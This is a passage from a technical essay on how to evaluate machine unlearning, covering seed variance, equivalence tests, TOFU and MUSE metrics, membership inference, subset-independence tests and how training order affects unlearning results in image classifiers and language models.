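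Fine-tuning the Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes, so Lanyon and colleagues argue that training with several seeds is practical even for language models once pretraining is finished. But all five of their models started from the same pretrained Llama, so the spread among them doesn't include variation from pretraining. That variation would matter if the text to be forgotten had been in the pretraining data.

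## When seed variance changes the verdict

The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the claim. Ten seeds can be enough to show that one unlearning method works better than another, but far too few to show that a method matches retraining or that a model has forgotten one photograph.

### "Method A beats method B"

Andreou and colleagues ran their face-recognition experiments with ten seeds, and each seed changed the original model, the forget set of 18 photographs and the unlearning run all at once. The table gives each model's accuracy on the forget set minus the retrained model's, in percentage points, as a mean and standard deviation over the seeds. A ViT (vision transformer) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

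| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +2.8 ± 24.3 | +8.3 ± 5.4 |
| Bad Teacher | −35.0 ± 25.9 | −8.3 ± 8.0 |
| Random labels | −48.9 ± 34.0 | −76.7 ± 11.9 |
| SSD | −75.0 ± 19.5 | −55.0 ± 38.0 |

With the ViT, random labels fell 68 points further below the retrained model than Bad Teacher did. The standard deviations are only about 10 points, so almost any seed would have put the two methods in this order. With ResNet-18, the difference is 14 points and the standard deviations are 26 and 34. If the two methods' results were normally distributed and independent, a single seed would reverse the order about 37% of the time. Even with ten seeds, the difference would have a standard error of 13.5 points, about as large as the difference.

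The results are probably not unrelated, because at each seed both methods started from the same original model and had the same photographs to forget. An unusual seed may push both results the same way, and comparing the methods seed by seed cancels that shared part. If the results have standard deviations s_A and s_B and a correlation of r, then

variance of the difference = s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B

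With r = 0.9, the standard error falls from 13.5 points to 4.9, and a 14-point difference would be clear. The published results include means and standard deviations but not r, so they aren't enough to rank the methods. Andreou and colleagues say their numbers describe the software they built and do not rank the methods.

The small forget set accounts for only part of the spread. With 18 photographs, each one changes accuracy by 5.6 points. The retrained ResNet-18 models averaged 88.3% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, close to the 7.6 points that chance alone would produce if each photograph had an 88.3% chance of a correct label. But with 18 photographs, such chance can't produce a standard deviation above 12 points, so most of the 34-point standard deviation for random labels must have another cause.

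An average can also hide a rare failure. After fine-tuning, the ResNet-18 models' held-out accuracy averaged 95.1%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, these figures mean that one of the ten models was about 52% accurate and the other nine were nearly perfect. Someone who ran a single seed would have had a nine-in-ten chance of missing the failure. For SSD on the ViT, held-out accuracy averaged 44.5%, with a standard deviation of 45.6 points. Most of those models were probably either almost intact or ruined, with accuracy far from the average.

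Cadet and colleagues took rare failures into account when they compared 18 methods. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, with ten initialization seeds for each and a fixed 10% of the training data as the forget set. They counted a method as "failed" on a combination if any of its ten models was unusable, although a table caption gives a looser rule. Unlearning with Fisher noise failed on all nine combinations.

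They also sorted the methods on each combination into best, average and worst groups instead of ranking them strictly, because two methods at 98% and 99% accuracy have practically tied. They then counted how often each method landed in each group. The sorting depends on the distances between averages and ignores the spread across seeds, which the results tables leave out. Error here is the sum of the relative differences from the retrained model's accuracy on the forget, retain and held-out sets. On FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) with ResNet-18, this error averaged 0.02 for the best group and 0.05 for the middle group. Without standard deviations, a reader can't tell whether ten other seeds would have moved a method from one group to the other. On CIFAR-100, the same two groups averaged 0.09 and 0.42, so chance is less likely to have put a method in the wrong group.

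Running more seeds doesn't show how a method will do on other data. The overall winner, Masked-Small-Gradients, was in the best group for accuracy on eight of the nine combinations. On the ninth, CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its models correctly classified only 38% of the forget set, compared with 55% for the retrained models.

### Why the competition's rankings were stable

Triantafillou and colleagues found much steadier rankings in their analysis of the NeurIPS competition. The order of the methods was the same whether the team trained new models for every repetition or reused one large set. With 20 repetitions and 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models in each, training new models every time requires 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models, while reusing one set requires 1,024 of each.

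Both findings can be true because the competition's scores come from so many models. With a standard deviation of 34 points, the standard error is 11 points after ten seeds but only about 1 point after 1,024. The competition also used the same forget set throughout, with hundreds of photographs, whereas Andreou and colleagues drew 18 new photographs for every seed. Finally, a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a change in the evaluation that raises every score by the same amount does not change the ranking.

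The stability applies to different ways of evaluating the methods on the same data. When Triantafillou and colleagues tested the leading entries on a different dataset, of handwritten letters and digits, with little or no retuning, only some still beat older methods. For the entry from a team called Fanchuan, they found no good settings in the range they searched.

Fanchuan's entry was also the one underrated by the third design, which used a single original model. The entry adds no random noise of its own, and such a method can get a bad score even if it is perfect. As an invented example, suppose that across many original models, the method gives a photograph the same distribution of confidence scores as retraining does, a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Starting from one original model, it gives almost the same score every time, say 0.3, with a standard deviation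 of 0.05 from hardware noise.

A rule that labels any score between 0.15 and 0.45 "unlearned" then misses only 0.27% of the unlearned models and wrongly includes 11.4% of the retrained ones. With δ = 0, the competition's formula gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − 0.114) / 0.0027) ≈ 5.8

which is close to the worst finite estimate possible with 512 models of each kind. With a new original model for every run, the estimate would be near zero apart from sampling error. Running the method more often on the same original model wouldn't help. In the competition itself, the bias didn't cost Fanchuan the win, since Cadet and colleagues list its method in first place.

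### "This model matches retraining"

Failing to find a significant difference from retraining is weak evidence that an unlearning method matches it when only a few models are compared. Suppose that a method leaves the forget loss 0.10 too low on average, and that the loss varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.10. If an experimenter compares three retrained models with three unlearned ones, a standard t-test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about 16% of the time, so the method would usually appear to match retraining. Using fewer models would make this error even more likely.

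An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is too large, and the experimenter has to rule that out.

1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin m, the largest gap that would still count as a match.
2. Measure the difference between the two groups' average losses.
3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the true difference.
4. Declare a match only if the whole interval lies between −m and m.

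The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap of m or more and one to rule out a gap of −m or less. With a margin of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group, the procedure gives the following results.

| Models per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Standard test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.19 | No difference found | No match shown |
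| 100 | 0.02 | −0.003 to 0.043 | No difference found | Match |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.013 to 0.027 | Difference found | Match |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.057 to 0.103 | Difference found | No match shown |

The standard test gives the same result in the first two rows, although three models per group provide almost no evidence. In the third row, the two tests are consistent because the gap is real but smaller than the experimenter had decided would matter.

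If the true gap is zero and the losses have standard deviation σ, the number of models per group needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = 17σ² / m²

That is about 69 models per group in this example. A method whose true gap is close to the margin needs many more.

The experimenter has to choose the margin in advance, because otherwise they could pick one slightly wider than the interval they got. The margin should also be well below the memorization gap. In the earlier table of invented losses, the gap was 0.53, so a margin of 0.05 would allow about a tenth of it to remain. If the gap were only 0.04, the original model could pass the same test without any unlearning.

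A noisy measure may need even more models. Triantafillou and colleagues applied a simple membership inference test to 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models for each method. The test's accuracy varied so much that they couldn't make strong claims about how it related to their own forgetting score.

Matching average losses is also not enough if the spread of the losses differs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how removing training examples changes the distribution of models that training can produce. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Removing a different example moved the average most. They also found handwritten digits whose removal mainly changed the variance of a model's output, and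 confirmed this by retraining.

An unlearned model's loss could therefore be right on average but vary too much or too little between seeds. An equivalence test on the averages would miss this, so the experimenter should also compare the spreads or use a per-example score, such as KLoM, that compares whole distributions.

### "This datapoint is forgotten"

Suppose a photograph's loss averages 2.0 across retrained models and 1.8 across unlearned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If we compared one model of each kind, the unlearned model would have the lower loss only 61% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

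The number of models needed to detect the shift follows in three steps.

1. With n models per group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of Δ at the 5% level, Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%).
3. Solving Δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

With a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 and a shift of Δ = 0.2, this takes about 98 models per group. The number of models depends only on the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation, and halving the shift at the same standard deviation quadruples it.

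| Shift in loss | Shift in standard deviations | Models per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,570 |

With ten models per group, a test would detect the shift of 0.2 only about one time in seven, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that the method had removed the photograph's influence. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 107 models per group if the true shift is zero, and about 309 if it is 0.1.

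Pairing can reduce these numbers. If each unlearned model is paired with a retrained model and their losses have correlation r, the experimenter needs about 98 × (1 − r) pairs to detect the shift of 0.2. But as described earlier, matching seeds don't guarantee a high correlation.

A highly memorized datapoint is much easier to judge. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, the mislabeled cat's losses of 0.001 and 3.9 are nearly eight standard deviations apart, so one model would be enough to show that unlearning had failed.

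### How much removing one example changes a model

Research on training data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, suggests that most single removals have small effects. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers with and without one example and measured the change in loss on test images. They used ten initializations and the last five saved versions of each model. For every pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the removal had no effect.

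| Training data | Average p-value |
|---|---|
| 150 images of three digits (MNIST) | 0.331 |
| 500 images from CIFAR-10 | 0.692 |
| All 60,000 training images in MNIST | 0.761 |

The usual threshold for a detectable effect is 0.05, so for most pairs the effect was too small to distinguish from the noise. The average for the 150 digits fell to 0.025 when the initialization was fixed and only the data order varied. Replacing the small network with a vision transformer raised the average to 0.786.

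These p-values are only a rough guide. If no removal had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages of 0.692 and 0.761 suggest that the p-values were too high. The models with and without the example started from the same initializations, so their losses tended to rise and fall together. The variance formula ignored this pairing, which is one likely reason the p-values were too high. Treating five saved versions of one model as if they were independent models would tend to have the opposite effect, making p-values too low.

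The experiment also measured the effect on *other* images. Leaving an example out usually affects the loss on that example more than the loss on others, as with the mislabeled cat. For unlearning, the results therefore apply most directly to whether removing a datapoint should change the model's behavior on retained or held-out data. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with a clear and consistent effect in most of their experiments, but these pairs were rare.

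Earlier researchers had found that attribution methods poorly predicted the outcome of removing one example and retraining, and some had blamed the methods. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later argued, more optimistically, that removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, so many models are needed to see the change. In their experiments, common attribution methods approximated the new distribution well, even though no method could predict which model a particular training run would produce.

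When a datapoint has a small effect on a model, there may be little to remove, but checking whether a method has removed that effect takes many models.

More seeds can't correct a biased test, however. Cadet and colleagues applied a population test, which uses one rule for all images, to ten ResNet-18 models retrained on CIFAR-100 without the forget set. In all ten models, the test wrongly classified the same 10% of the forget set as training data. Random guessing would classify only one image in 1,024 this way all ten times. Someone who took ten matching results as proof of remaining influence would be wrong about every one of these images. Per-example tests avoid the problem by comparing each image's loss with that image's losses under retrained models.

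### The method and the deployed model

A claim about an unlearning method covers all the models it might produce, so testing with more training seeds makes the evidence stronger. But a company that has to delete someone's photograph usually has one original model and will deploy one unlearned model. Running the method on original models trained with other seeds shows how it tends to behave, but not what it did to the company's model.

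Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction for data attribution. They treat the trained model as random, but point out that in practice one could treat it as fixed, because people want explanations of a particular model. The model retrained without the example would still be random, since no one can say which retrained model the company would have ended up with. For unlearning, we then compare one loss with a distribution of losses.

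In the example with averages of 2.0 and 1.8, suppose the deployed model's loss on the photograph is 1.8. About 34% of retrained models would have an even lower loss, so that loss would be ordinary for a retrained model. Someone who knew both distributions exactly and had to guess from the loss whether a model was unlearned or retrained would be right only 58% of the time. Retraining thousands more models would help estimate the average loss more precisely, but it wouldn't make the losses vary less.

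A study with 98 models per group could therefore correctly find that the method leaves the loss too low on average, even though the loss of the deployed model provides almost no evidence either way. The company could not conclude from an ordinary loss that the photograph has no remaining influence.

A good average can also include a failed model. In the face-recognition experiments, the fine-tuned ResNet-18 models' average forget-set accuracy was within three points of the retrained models', but one of the ten had collapsed. A company that relied on the average might deploy a collapsed model. It could detect the collapse by measuring that model's held-out accuracy, which requires no retraining.

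Choosing among several unlearning runs changes the method. If a company runs unlearning ten times and deploys the model whose loss on the photograph is closest to an estimated target, the average over all ten runs doesn't describe the deployed model. To evaluate this procedure, an experimenter would have to repeat all of it, including the choice of the best run, on many original models.

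## Language models, where full retraining is rarely affordable

The tests described so far need at least one retrained model, and the most careful ones need hundreds. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model trains on trillions of tokens of general text, is too expensive to repeat for these tests. Evaluators can instead add the forget set in a short later stage and repeat only that stage, compare the forget set with text the model has never seen, or look for traces of training inside a single model.

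### Loss on a passage of text

For a passage of T tokens, the loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use each question about a fictitious author as a prompt and average over the tokens of the answer only. They report e^(−loss), a kind of average probability per token, which is high when the loss is low.

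Because the loss is averaged over tokens, it depends on how wordy a passage is. One TOFU answer gives an author's genre, historical fiction, in a full sentence. Suppose the sentence has 12 tokens, and only two of them name the genre. The original model has a loss of 0.05 on every token. A retrained model has the same loss on the ten tokens that repeat the question or follow from grammar, but a loss of 3 on the other two. The memorization gap is then 0.49. If the training answer had been only the two genre tokens, the gap for the same fact would be 2.95.

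Adding up the token losses gives 5.9 in both cases, but long passages then have high losses just because they are long. The average over a set can also be taken per passage or per token. If a set has one article of 1,000 tokens with a mean token loss of 2 and ten notes of 20 tokens each with a mean token loss of 4, the average is 3.8 per passage and 2.3 per token.

The target also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard license notice has a loss near zero under any model trained on other copies of it. A model that has never seen a particular randomly generated number has an expected loss of at least ln 10, or about 2.303, per digit on it. Random digits are therefore a rare kind of data whose target we roughly know without retraining.

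Scores that compare a model's written answer with the true one have the same problem. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Past* that these scores count every token, although only a few carry the fact. In their experiment, a model retrained without data on the forgotten authors still scored 0.37 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

They therefore asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the unlearned model's answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or a deliberately wrong one. After RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set, the true answer was closest for only 8% of the questions. By that measure, RMU caused more forgetting than any other method in the comparison. But the retrained model's answer was also closest for only 8%, partly because the RMU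 model often refused to answer.

### The exact passage and a paraphrase

Training on one wording lowers the loss on that wording more than on others, and unlearning can raise the loss just as selectively. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which rephrasing the input raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold. An unlearned model may therefore have a high loss on the exact passage and a low loss on the same fact in other words.

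For this reason, Maini and colleagues base their main test on a paraphrase. For each question, they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the true answer and five wrong answers in a similar form. The *truth ratio* is

truth ratio = (average of e^(−loss) over the wrong answers) / (e^(−loss) of the paraphrase)

If the paraphrase has a loss of 0.7 and each wrong answer has a loss of 2.0, the ratio is e^(0.7 − 2.0), or 0.27, so the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer. A model that hasn't learned the fact might have a loss of 1.6 on the paraphrase and 1.5 on each wrong answer, which gives a ratio of 1.1.

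The ratio depends only on the difference between the losses, so a ruined model with losses of 9.0 and 8.9 also has a ratio of 1.1. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model producing gibberish can pass their test for this reason, and they always report the result with a score for general usefulness.

### What TOFU's p-value means

The authors in TOFU are invented, so they should not appear in any model's pretraining data. An experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model on data about all 200 authors and another on data about only the retained ones. The second copy is a true retrained model for the fine-tuning stage, and producing it takes minutes or hours instead of months.

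*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with this retrained model.

1. Compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question under each model.
2. For every value x, find the share of questions with a ratio of at most x, again under each model.
3. Let D be the largest difference between the two shares.
4. Convert D into a p-value with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

With n questions, the test finds a difference at significance level α when

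D > √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √(2/n)

The p-value is the smallest α for which this holds. Solving for it gives

p = 2e^(−nD²)

This is accurate for small p-values. Larger ones need further terms, which the table includes. TOFU has forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors, with 20 questions about each author.

| Largest difference D | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
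| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00000003 | practically 0 |

The p-value is calculated assuming that both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so it is not the probability that the model has forgotten the authors. It does not measure how close the two models are either, because it also depends on the number of questions. In the second row, the same difference gives a p-value close to 1 with 40 questions and below the usual 5% threshold with 400.

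*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1. With 40 questions, 0.99 corresponds to a D of about 0.1. A forget quality of 0.70 on 400 questions corresponds to a D of 0.05, which would be a closer match.

The small set also makes failures hard to detect. Maini and colleagues compared an original and a retrained Llama-2-7B model on 400 questions and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which implies a D of 0.33. On 40 questions, the same D would give a p-value of about 0.03, so a model that had forgotten nothing would only just fail. Even so, none of their four unlearning methods reached 0.05 on the two-author set.

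The test assumes the two sets of ratios are independent, but both models answer the same questions. Ignoring this pairing tends to raise the p-value, as it probably did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. When Maini and colleagues compared three retrained models with each other, using data none of them had trained on, the p-values were 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99. If the assumption held, p-values from such comparisons would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

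A high forget quality therefore means only that the test did not detect a difference. An equivalence test on D, with a margin chosen in advance, would be better evidence of a match.

### Which scores can tell trained models from untrained ones

Dorna and colleagues tested how well unlearning scores detect whether a model has learned particular facts. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in various formats, and 30 versions on similar data without those facts. A score's *faithfulness* is the probability that it ranks a random model from the first group above a random one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

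They also checked whether a verdict of "forgotten" still holds after two changes to an unlearned model. The first is quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision and shouldn't bring forgotten facts back. The second is training on the forget set again, which should not restore those facts faster than a retrained model learns them. The best score on each check is 1.

| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization | Training again |
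|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the exact answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference test on the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which did best overall, depends on how much of an answer's beginning the model needs before it completes the rest word for word.

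The third row is the forget loss in another form, and it ranked the models correctly only 82% of the time. The membership inference test, which compares the same loss with the loss on held-out questions, ranked them correctly 93% of the time. With 30 models in each group, the standard error of a value near 0.93 is about 0.035, so the top three faithfulness scores are practically tied.

The last two columns are harder to interpret because Dorna and colleagues tested different scores on different models. For each score, they excluded models that it did not classify as unlearned, as well as models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness. A low value may therefore reflect poor unlearning as much as a poor score.

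Faithfulness also concerns whether a model has the facts, not whether it resembles a retrained model. The difference matters when Dorna and colleagues rank unlearning methods by a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The retrained model gets only 0.58 out of 1, because the ranking always rewards more forgetting and the retrained model's forgetting score is 0.31. Gradient difference has a forgetting score of 0.97, but its privacy score is 0.003 because it overshot the retrained model by so much.

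The best score can change with the kind of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the exercise with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text, and found that the best score overall was BLEU, a simple measure of overlap between word sequences. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the highest faithfulness but was less robust than the truth ratio.

### MUSE and the privacy leakage score

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text instead of text about invented authors. One of their collections is a set of BBC news articles from after August 2023, too recent to be in the pretraining data of Llama-2 7B. They randomly divided the articles into forget, retain and held-out sets, then fine-tuned an original and a retrained model.

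Their privacy score starts from Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test that looks only at the least likely tokens in each passage. Ignoring the easy tokens reduces the dilution described above. Let AUC be the probability that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out passage. Then

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

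A large negative value means undershooting, and a large positive one means overshooting. The table gives this value in percent. It also gives ROUGE scores out of 100 for how well the model continues forgotten articles word for word and answers questions about forgotten and retained articles.

| Model | Privacy leakage | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
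|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization with retain-set training | 105.8 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from a random division. A leakage of 105.8% therefore means an AUC of about 0.97, so a forgotten article almost always looked less familiar than one that was never in the model's training data.

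The same model was much worse than the retrained model at continuing the forgotten articles, but much better at answering questions about them. Unlearning had suppressed the exact text more than retraining would have, while leaving too much of the factual content in place.

Of the eight methods tested on news, plain gradient ascent had leakage closest to zero, but only because the model had collapsed. A random classifier can pass U-LiRA in a similar way.

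Dividing by the retrained model's AUC also makes the scale uneven. If the forget set is naturally harder than the held-out set and the retrained AUC is 0.8, the worst possible overshoot scores only +25%, while the worst undershoot still scores −100%.

### Held-out text for data from pretraining

Fine-tuned benchmarks can't show whether a model has forgotten text from its pretraining data, because every model in the comparison shares the same pretraining. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024) compared seven unlearning methods on pretraining data from scientific papers, books and GitHub code. It used performance on unseen text of the same kind to estimate how a retrained model would perform on the forget set, and called this "approximate retraining".

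Using held-out loss as the target for forget loss is harder with text. The safest source of unseen text is material written after the model's training data ends, but it contains new names and events, which can raise the loss. Suppose the forget set is news articles from 2022, and a retrained model would have a loss of 2.40 on them and 2.60 on articles from 2024. Using the newer articles would set the target 0.20 too high. If the original model was trained on each 2022 article only once and has a loss of 2.35 on them, that error is four times the 0.05 gap due to memorization.

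Older text avoids the shift in subject matter, but someone has to establish that the model never trained on it. Even if a document is missing from the training data, quotations or copies of it may be present. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers' data filtering is opaque, which makes it hard to find unseen text for each kind of data.

One method uses scrambled text as the reference instead of a retrained model. Unlearning stops when the model's perplexity on the forget set is close to the original model's perplexity on a scrambled version of the same text, which has a similar vocabulary but no longer makes sense. This target is easy to compute but probably too high. For example, if the text to forget is all the code in the programming language C, a model retrained without it would still know related languages, so it should predict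 real C programs better than scrambled ones.

### A test that needs no retrained model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, look for traces of training in how a model represents a set of examples. They reason that examples used in training have shaped the same parameters, so the model's activations on them should depend on each other more than activations on unseen examples do. To test a set:

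1. Divide it at random into two halves of n examples and pair each example in one half with one in the other.
2. Record the network's activations on every example.
3. For every two examples in the same half, compute the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activations and σ is a chosen scale. Identical activations have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0.
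4. Compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when examples that are similar in one half tend to have partners that are similar in the other.
5. Shuffle the pairs 200 times and record the HSIC each time.
6. Repeat all this for a set of retained examples and a set of held-out ones. The tested set counts as forgotten if its 200 values are distributed more like those of the held-out set.

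If K and L are the tables of similarities for the two halves, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages, then

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The test needs no retrained model, but it does need some data known to be in the training set and some known not to be. It also assumes that these two reference sets resemble the forget set in everything except training. Sometimes they don't even differ from each other in the expected way, and then the test can't be used.

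The shuffling makes the statistic hard to interpret as dependence. Any link between a particular example in one half and its partner disappears when the pairs are shuffled. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the HSIC is approximately

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) / n

where s₁ and s₂ are the average similarities within each half. This average depends only on how spread out the activations are. The test may still work, because training can change that spread, but it could then be fooled by anything else that changes it.

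Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained image classifiers, where they knew which examples had been in the training data. They measured its F1 score, which would be about 0.5 for guessing. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data.

| Data and network | 400 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
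| House numbers, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The test needs hundreds or thousands of examples, so it can't judge a single datapoint. It also works better on models that fit their training data closely. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.69 after a tenth of the training and 0.95 after four-fifths of it.

When applied to unlearning, the test can give a very different result from accuracy. Using the network's final output, it classed 87% of forget-set samples as unseen for retrained models, 84% after the random-labels method and 3% after Unroll, another unlearning method. The random-labels method therefore came close to retraining on this test, but its forget-set accuracy was 98.6%, well above the retrained models' 93.3%. Accuracy after Unroll was also well above that level, at 99.2%.

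Zhang and colleagues tried the test on image classifiers and an image generator, but not on text. Pretraining often uses each document only a few times, so the signal in a language model may be closer to the signal in their barely trained classifiers.

### When the order of training matters

Language models usually go through several stages of training on different data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* argues that the order of these stages affects what unlearning does, even when the data is the same. The argument is about *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set and have no information about the order.

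A model with one parameter θ is enough to show the idea. It predicts θx for an input x, and its loss is (θx − y)². One step of gradient ascent changes θ to

θ + 2ηx(θx − y)

where η is the step size. Now take two models that trained on the same data in different orders and ended with slightly different parameters. When we subtract one update from the other, y cancels, and the difference between the parameters is multiplied by 1 + 2ηx² at every step. If that factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps.

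The paper proves a version of this for linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. The models' predictions diverge exponentially, so after enough steps the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem gives little information about short runs, so the paper also tested language models. It fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three datasets stayed in the same order. The paper then tried to make each model unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of typical refusals fell after one pass of gradient ascent.

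| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in the results, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last in training, although the text mentions only one exception. The order of training matters for benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, where the data to forget normally comes in the final stage. Methods tuned on these benchmarks may be too strong for data from earlier stages.

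Order also affected other abilities. After the same unlearning procedure, the loss of accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some Llama models had nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained prompts before unlearning, but diverged during it. The original model's losses are therefore not enough to predict the effect of a given number of unlearning steps.

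In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned two paraphrases of an unsafe answer to each of 40 prompts, then unlearned one wording of each answer. Only the targeted wording became less likely under four of the six training orders, while both became less likely under the other two.

These experiments compare unlearned models with each other, not with retrained ones. They show that order changes the result, but not how far any of the models is from the retrained model it should match.

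### A separate target for each training history

The retrained model should arguably go through the same training stages as the original, in the same order, with only the forget set missing. Two original models with different histories therefore have different retrained models, and there is no reason to expect one target loss to suit both. A developer who kept training records still has a well-defined target, apart from variation between seeds, but someone who downloads a model with an unknown history can't tell which target applies.

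Long runs of gradient ascent fail even when each unlearned model has its own retrained model as a target. In the linear case, the distance between the two unlearned models keeps growing while the distance between the two retrained models stays fixed, so at least one unlearned model must eventually be far from its target.

An unlearning method can avoid full retraining by using the training history. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, start from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set.

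1. Fine-tune the old checkpoint, with parameters θ₀, on the forget set to get θ₁.
2. Treat θ₁ − θ₀ as an estimate of what the forget set does to the parameters.
3. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the final model's parameters.

An optional step adds a similar difference computed on retained data. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, because it uses more than the final model and the forget set.

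In one experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text, so the data to forget was not the last data it trained on. The retrained model was trained on both datasets in the same order, but without the 20 authors to be forgotten. The original model's forget quality was about 10⁻¹². Unlearning with a checkpoint from before the TOFU stage raised it to 0.42 or 0.70, depending on the checkpoint. With a checkpoint from just after that stage, when the model already knew the authors, forget quality reached only about 10⁻⁹.

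With 400 questions, forget qualities of 0.42 and 0.70 correspond to a D of about 0.06 and 0.05, a much closer match than a forget quality of 0.99 indicates with 40 questions. But GPT-4o judged the better model's answers closest to the retrained model's for only 45% of the questions, compared with 98% for the retrained model itself. Most individual answers therefore didn't match, even though the distributions of truth ratios nearly agreed. The experiment also used only one order of stages. A direct test of the reply would require training models in several orders and comparing each unlearned model with a retrained model that shares its history.

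## What matching losses cannot show

Two models can have the same loss on every example and still differ internally. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each label. The loss depends only on the scores, so any part of the features that the last layer doesn't use has no effect on the loss.

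Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use this fact in a short proof. For example, suppose a network has three features and its last layer uses only the first two. A retrained model gives a deleted photograph the features (2, 1, 0), and an unlearned model gives it (2, 1, 5). For every other image, the two models have identical features, and the third is 0. The models' outputs are always the same, so all three losses match, as would any score computed from outputs, such as KLoM. But anyone who can read the unlearned model's third feature can pick out the deleted photograph.

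Real networks have plenty of room for such a trace. ResNet-18 has 512 features, and with ten labels, at least 502 independent combinations of them don't affect the scores. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that any unlearning method produces one.

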